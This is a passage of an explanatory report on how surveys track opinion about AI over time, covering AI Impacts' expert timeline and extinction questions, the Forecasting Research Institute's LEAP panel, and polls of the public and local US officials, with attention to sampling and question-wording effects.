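| Risk | How likely is it that AI causes a disaster that kills more than a million people in the next 20 years? |
| Benefit | How likely is it that AI leads to cures for several major diseases in the next 20 years? |
| Regulation | Should companies need government approval before they release their most powerful AI systems? |
| Spending | Would you vote for a programme to test powerful AI systems if it cost your household $50 a year in tax? |

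Pew's question is about whether regulation has gone far enough, so a strict new law could move people into a less worried group without changing their minds. The regulation item avoids this by asking people what they want. The tax item avoids the same problem for spending, although the pollster would have to decide whether to adjust the $50 for inflation.

Pollsters next need a short classifier like the four climate questions, because few will pay to ask a dozen questions in every wave. Diffusion has already made a start by recruiting its April 2026 focus groups with a screener made of the questions that best identified each mindset.

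Detecting a change in the size of a small group requires a large sample, even if the classifier makes no mistakes. With 1,000 people per wave and a design effect of 1.5, a group the size of the Uncertain Middle would have to grow by about 3.5 percentage points, or nearly a third, for the change to be statistically significant.

The hardest requirement is to keep checking, as AI changes, that the groups still mean the same thing. If chatbots became much more accurate while layoffs spread, people might worry less about inaccurate information and more about jobs. Rafe and colleagues' Extreme Alarm group could shrink under the old rule because fewer people would be extremely concerned about everything, even if people were just as worried overall. A test of measurement invariance could detect this if enough of the other items had kept their meaning to link the waves.

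Every few waves, a tracking survey would also need a new model for classifying respondents. Diffusion warns that Alarmed Populists could move from wanting AI regulated to wanting it banned, and a model that doesn't use a question about a ban would miss the change.

The quickest first step would be to ask another sample from the same pool Pew's nine questions. Rafe and colleagues' published intervals imply that a change of about two points in a group's share would be significant with a sample as large as theirs. Pew could also invite people who answered in 2024, which would show how many had moved in each direction between Concerned Pragmatists and Extreme Alarm. Pew would need to add questions on catastrophe and safety spending to the same wave, outside the original formula, so that a later segmentation could include those topics.

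## How are experts and officials followed over time?

Differences between waves of an expert survey are harder to interpret than differences between polls of the public. Pollsters can check a public sample against the census, but nobody keeps a similar list of AI experts. Most researchers also ignore survey invitations, and the field has grown so fast that two samples taken a few years apart contain largely different people.

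### Who counts as an expert?

Researchers have chosen their respondents in very different ways. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London in 1972, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom combined four separate samples in 2012, and Toby Walsh later surveyed AI and robotics researchers alongside online readers of an article about a poker-playing program.

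The choice of experts affects the results. MIT FutureTech, a research group, recruited 272 specialists in AI risk, who judged that, without further precautions, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (GlobeNewswire, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026). When another team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in general an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The questions explain part of the difference, since FutureTech counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. But people who specialise in AI risk also probably thought it was serious before they chose the job.

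Surveys of AI researchers may have the opposite bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that these surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Someone who thought in 2015 that machine learning was a dead end is unlikely to have published a paper on it in 2023.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who recently published at certain leading conferences or in one leading journal, which avoids having to judge who is an expert. The table's last column gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

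| Survey | Where respondents had published | Responses analysed | Response rate | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | The same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 |
| October 2023 | Five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | The same five conferences and journal | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

For the latest wave, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, but 472 came from people it had invited by mistake. It published the results only in September 2026, so they can't show how researchers reacted to that summer's incidents.

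To calculate the 50% date, AI Impacts asks each respondent for three estimates. Some people give the years by which they expect the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others give the chance after three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and finds the year when the average reaches 50%.

The question format makes a large difference. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed similar researchers in 2019. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), reports that people who named years expected high-level machine intelligence 57% sooner than people who gave probabilities. At that rate, a forecast of 40 years from people giving probabilities would be about 17 years from people naming years. AI Impacts uses both formats in every wave, which keeps the trend comparable but makes any single date a compromise between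 them.

The gap is even larger between two questions that should have nearly the same answer. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task and others when they will be able to do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported a forecast of a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116, 69 years later than the equivalent date for every task. In December 2024 the date for every occupation was 2098, still 56 years later. This makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

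AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that, just before the question about all occupations, respondents consider particular jobs, including one they expect to be among the last that machines can do. Picturing a surgeon or a priest may make a researcher more cautious than thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

It is therefore misleading to say only that researchers expect machines to match humans by 2042. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski recommends giving a range instead. He combined the answers to the two questions from an earlier wave and found a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

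### The extinction questions

AI Impacts words its question about human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, in three ways and assigns the versions at random. One version is about the chance that future AI advances will cause this outcome, another is about humans failing to control advanced AI, and a third covers only the next hundred years.

On the general version, Kestin and Soares report a median of 5% and an average of 16.2% among 1,321 researchers in 2023. In December 2024 the median was 10% and the average 18.3%. The doubling of the median exaggerates the change, because researchers mostly answer in round numbers and the median tends to jump from one to the next. It could have doubled even if the share of researchers answering 10% or more had risen only from 49% to 51%.

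The average rose by 2.1 percentage points, which could be chance. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the answers at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles in December 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%. If the standard deviation was about 23 percentage points in both waves, and half of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question in 2024 saw the general version, a rise would need to be about two points to be statistically significant.

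Researchers' answers vary widely, but about three-quarters put the chance at 1% or more. Most therefore agree that the risk isn't negligible, contrary to Hanania's conclusion that the field can't agree on anything.

A more serious objection is that worried researchers may be more likely to take part. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that its invitation mentions only the future of AI progress, that it pays respondents about $50, and that 95% of people who answered one question in 2023 finished the survey. Researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very capable AI gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that committed AI safety researchers didn't produce the 2023 result alone.

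But the high completion rate only describes the people who started the survey. In December 2024, nine in ten of those invited didn't reply, and their answers could have been higher or lower. AI Impacts found that women were about two-thirds as likely as researchers in general to respond in 2023 and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher chances of extinction. Correcting for these two biases would move the result in opposite directions.

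### Did researchers change their minds, or did the sample change?

Between 2016 and December 2024, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years passed in that time, so the expected arrival date moved 19 years earlier. Changes in wording can't explain this shift, because almost all the questions stayed the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

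The change in the sample is a more plausible explanation, because the expected date jumped most in the year that AI Impacts widened its pool. But if half of the 2023 respondents had published at the two original conferences and still expected 2059, the other half would have had to expect 2035 for the average to be 2047. A 24-year gap seems unlikely, especially since many researchers publish at several of these conferences. Recalculating the 2023 date using only respondents who had published at the original two would be a better test.

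Between 2023 and 2024 the pool stayed the same, but the response rate fell by a third. If nobody had changed their mind, the third who dropped out would have had to expect 2057, 15 years later than the people who kept responding expected.

A change in where respondents studied could also shift the average forecast. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers who had studied in Asia expected human-level machine intelligence 49% sooner than those who had studied in North America. As a hypothetical example, if Asian-educated researchers in 2023 expected it in 2038 and made up 40% of the sample, while everyone else expected it in 2053, the average would be 2047. Their share would have to rise to 73% to bring the average down to 2042, and a rise to 50% would lower it by only a year and a half.

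These calculations are rough because the 50% date isn't a simple average of people's answers. They suggest that a changed sample could explain a year or two of the latest five-year move, but probably not all of it. The date for every occupation also moved 18 years earlier between the two waves. AI Impacts chose at random who answered which question, so an unusual group of respondents to one question is unlikely to have produced the whole change.

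### Going back to the same researchers

Hardly anyone has surveyed the same AI researchers twice, but in 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They received 84 responses and could match 49 usable forecasts to the earlier ones. Among these 49 people, the forecast year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, even a 14-year shift could be due to chance.

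Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of conference authors, whose 50% date was 2060. When they reanalysed the 2016 answers with the same method, they got 2058, so opinion looked stable.

But the new sample forecast when machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, while the 49 returning researchers again answered the question about every task. The 90% target is easier and should come sooner, so forecasts may have shifted towards later dates, as they did in the panel, despite the apparent stability. Researchers had become more optimistic about progress on particular milestones. The date by which they gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034.

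AI Impacts could check its own trend in the same way, by writing to its 2,778 respondents from 2023. If it could match as large a share of them as Zhang and colleagues did, it would have about 390 people. With that many, a five-year shift would be only about as easy to distinguish from chance as the 14-year shift was in 2019, so AI Impacts would need a much better response rate.

### A standing panel of forecasters

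The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow the same people over time. The panel began in June 2025 with 339 experts, 60 *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts were 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute plans to survey the panel roughly once a month until 2028.

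It also asks people to explain their forecasts, and collected 1.7 million words of explanations in the first three waves. These can reveal disagreements that aren't visible in the forecasts alone. In the fourth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some forecasters attributed the rapid construction of data centres and high company valuations to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to let companies earn much more without hiring. A crash in technology shares would probably affect the two groups' forecasts very differently.

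The institute can later check experts' answers to many LEAP questions. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving only five of 15 problems, so one result shouldn't count for too much. But the institute had also found that experts underestimated progress on three earlier tests. Their dates for more distant events, which nobody can check yet, may therefore be too late.

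The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated a question in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The question, which it had asked nine months earlier, was how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8, of the century, such as electricity; and level 9, of the millennium, such as agriculture. The table gives the average expected level among people who answered both times.

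| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. That difference could easily be chance, but it leaves out the smaller changes that most people made, which the averages include. The experts' average rose by 0.20 levels. If the 74% who stayed within one level are a good guide to how much individuals varied, a rise of about 0.12 would be statistically significant, so the increase is probably real. However, it is small, and about a third of the original experts and superforecasters are missing from the comparison.

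In the same wave, experts gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Without that condition, their 50% date would be around 2057. LEAP's AGI only has to outperform professionals at non-physical work and can cost up to five times as much as a person. AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence has to do every task more cheaply than people, so it should arrive later, but its date is 2042. Differences in samples and question formats evidently matter more than differences in definitions.

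### When a vote share became a probability

In its first report on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute misreported a result about three scenarios for AI by 2030, in which progress is slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-winning novels, does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

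The question had actually asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. Critics pointed out that a scenario can be the closest match without everything in it coming true, and that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability.

An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 15% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, because people judge the same events differently. She would then answer 15% for the rapid scenario, although she sees no chance that it will be the best description.

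A forecast of 23% could also come from someone who sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 17% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. The vote share she expects is

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 17% = 23.3%

The two numbers can differ unless every panelist would judge the outcome the same way. Nobody can calculate her 10% from the 23% without her other two estimates.

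After readers pointed this out in November 2025, the institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. If the institute asks the question again, it can still compare the new vote shares with the old ones.

The AGI question in the eighth wave also depends on a vote, but respondents estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Their estimates are therefore only about what the panel will decide.

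### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys of officials have similar problems to surveys of experts, but the population is easier to define because there is a public record of who holds office. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, cities and townships. The first, in spring 2022, had 524 respondents, and the second, in May and June 2023, had 504.

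| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| The same, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points, more than the about 5.7 points needed for statistical significance with two separate samples of this size. The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16, which would also be significant if each wave included about 200 officials from each party. But the published percentages are unweighted, so a change in which officials responded could account for some of these shifts.

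ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause all came out between the two waves. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences. But the timing fits the jump in public concern that Pew found in 2023, which makes it more likely that officials reacted to the same events as the public.

Democratic and Republican officials had similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of almost every policy. About half of the officials said they didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they did, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any such decisions in the next few years. Because many felt uninformed, their opinions could change again once they have to consider an actual bill or budget.

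### Where experts and the public differ

In LEAP's first three waves, the public expected less AI progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts the institute compared, and more in 21%. For example, the median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. Experts expected self-driving cars to make 20% of rideshare trips by the end of that year, and the public expected 12%.

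The public also expects less good to come from AI than experts do. In LEAP's eighth wave, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected the same.

LEAP and Pew found almost identical results for experts, but their results for the public differ by 25 points. LEAP's members of the public are mostly people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, and by the eighth wave many had spent months making predictions about AI. They may have started out more interested in technology or become more favourable to AI through taking part. Pew's random sample therefore gives a better estimate of the gap between experts and the public.

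People can consistently expect both slow AI progress and harm from AI. For example, an expert might see an 80% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2040 and, if it can, a 10% chance that this would leave most people worse off. A member of the public might put both chances at 40%. The expert thinks the advance is twice as likely, but the overall chance of harm is 8% in the expert's view and 16% in the other person's.

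A person who thinks AI will hardly improve can still worry about harms that need no further progress, such as deepfakes, scams or a company replacing its staff with a bad chatbot. Experts share many of these worries. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83% of experts were substantially or extremely concerned that AI makes false information such as deepfakes easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In LEAP, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

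It's unclear whether the public sees more risk of extinction than researchers do. In the October 2026 Ipsos poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk. In December 2024, 26% of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power at 25% or more. How these results compare depends on what people mean by "high", and many would consider a 5% chance of extinction high. To compare them properly, a pollster would have to ask both the public and researchers for a probability over the same number of years.

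Researchers may now be moving closer to the public on how fast AI should develop. In December 2024, 34% of researchers told AI Impacts they would be most optimistic if progress over the next five years was slower than it was then, and another 34% chose faster progress. The share who chose much slower progress had risen from 5% to 9%, while the share who wanted more priority for safety research, 72%, was almost unchanged from 2023. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

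The two surveys can't show how much researchers' views changed, because a researcher could want the leading companies to slow down and still hope for faster progress in medical AI. AI Impacts could find out by repeating its own question, preferably with the same people.
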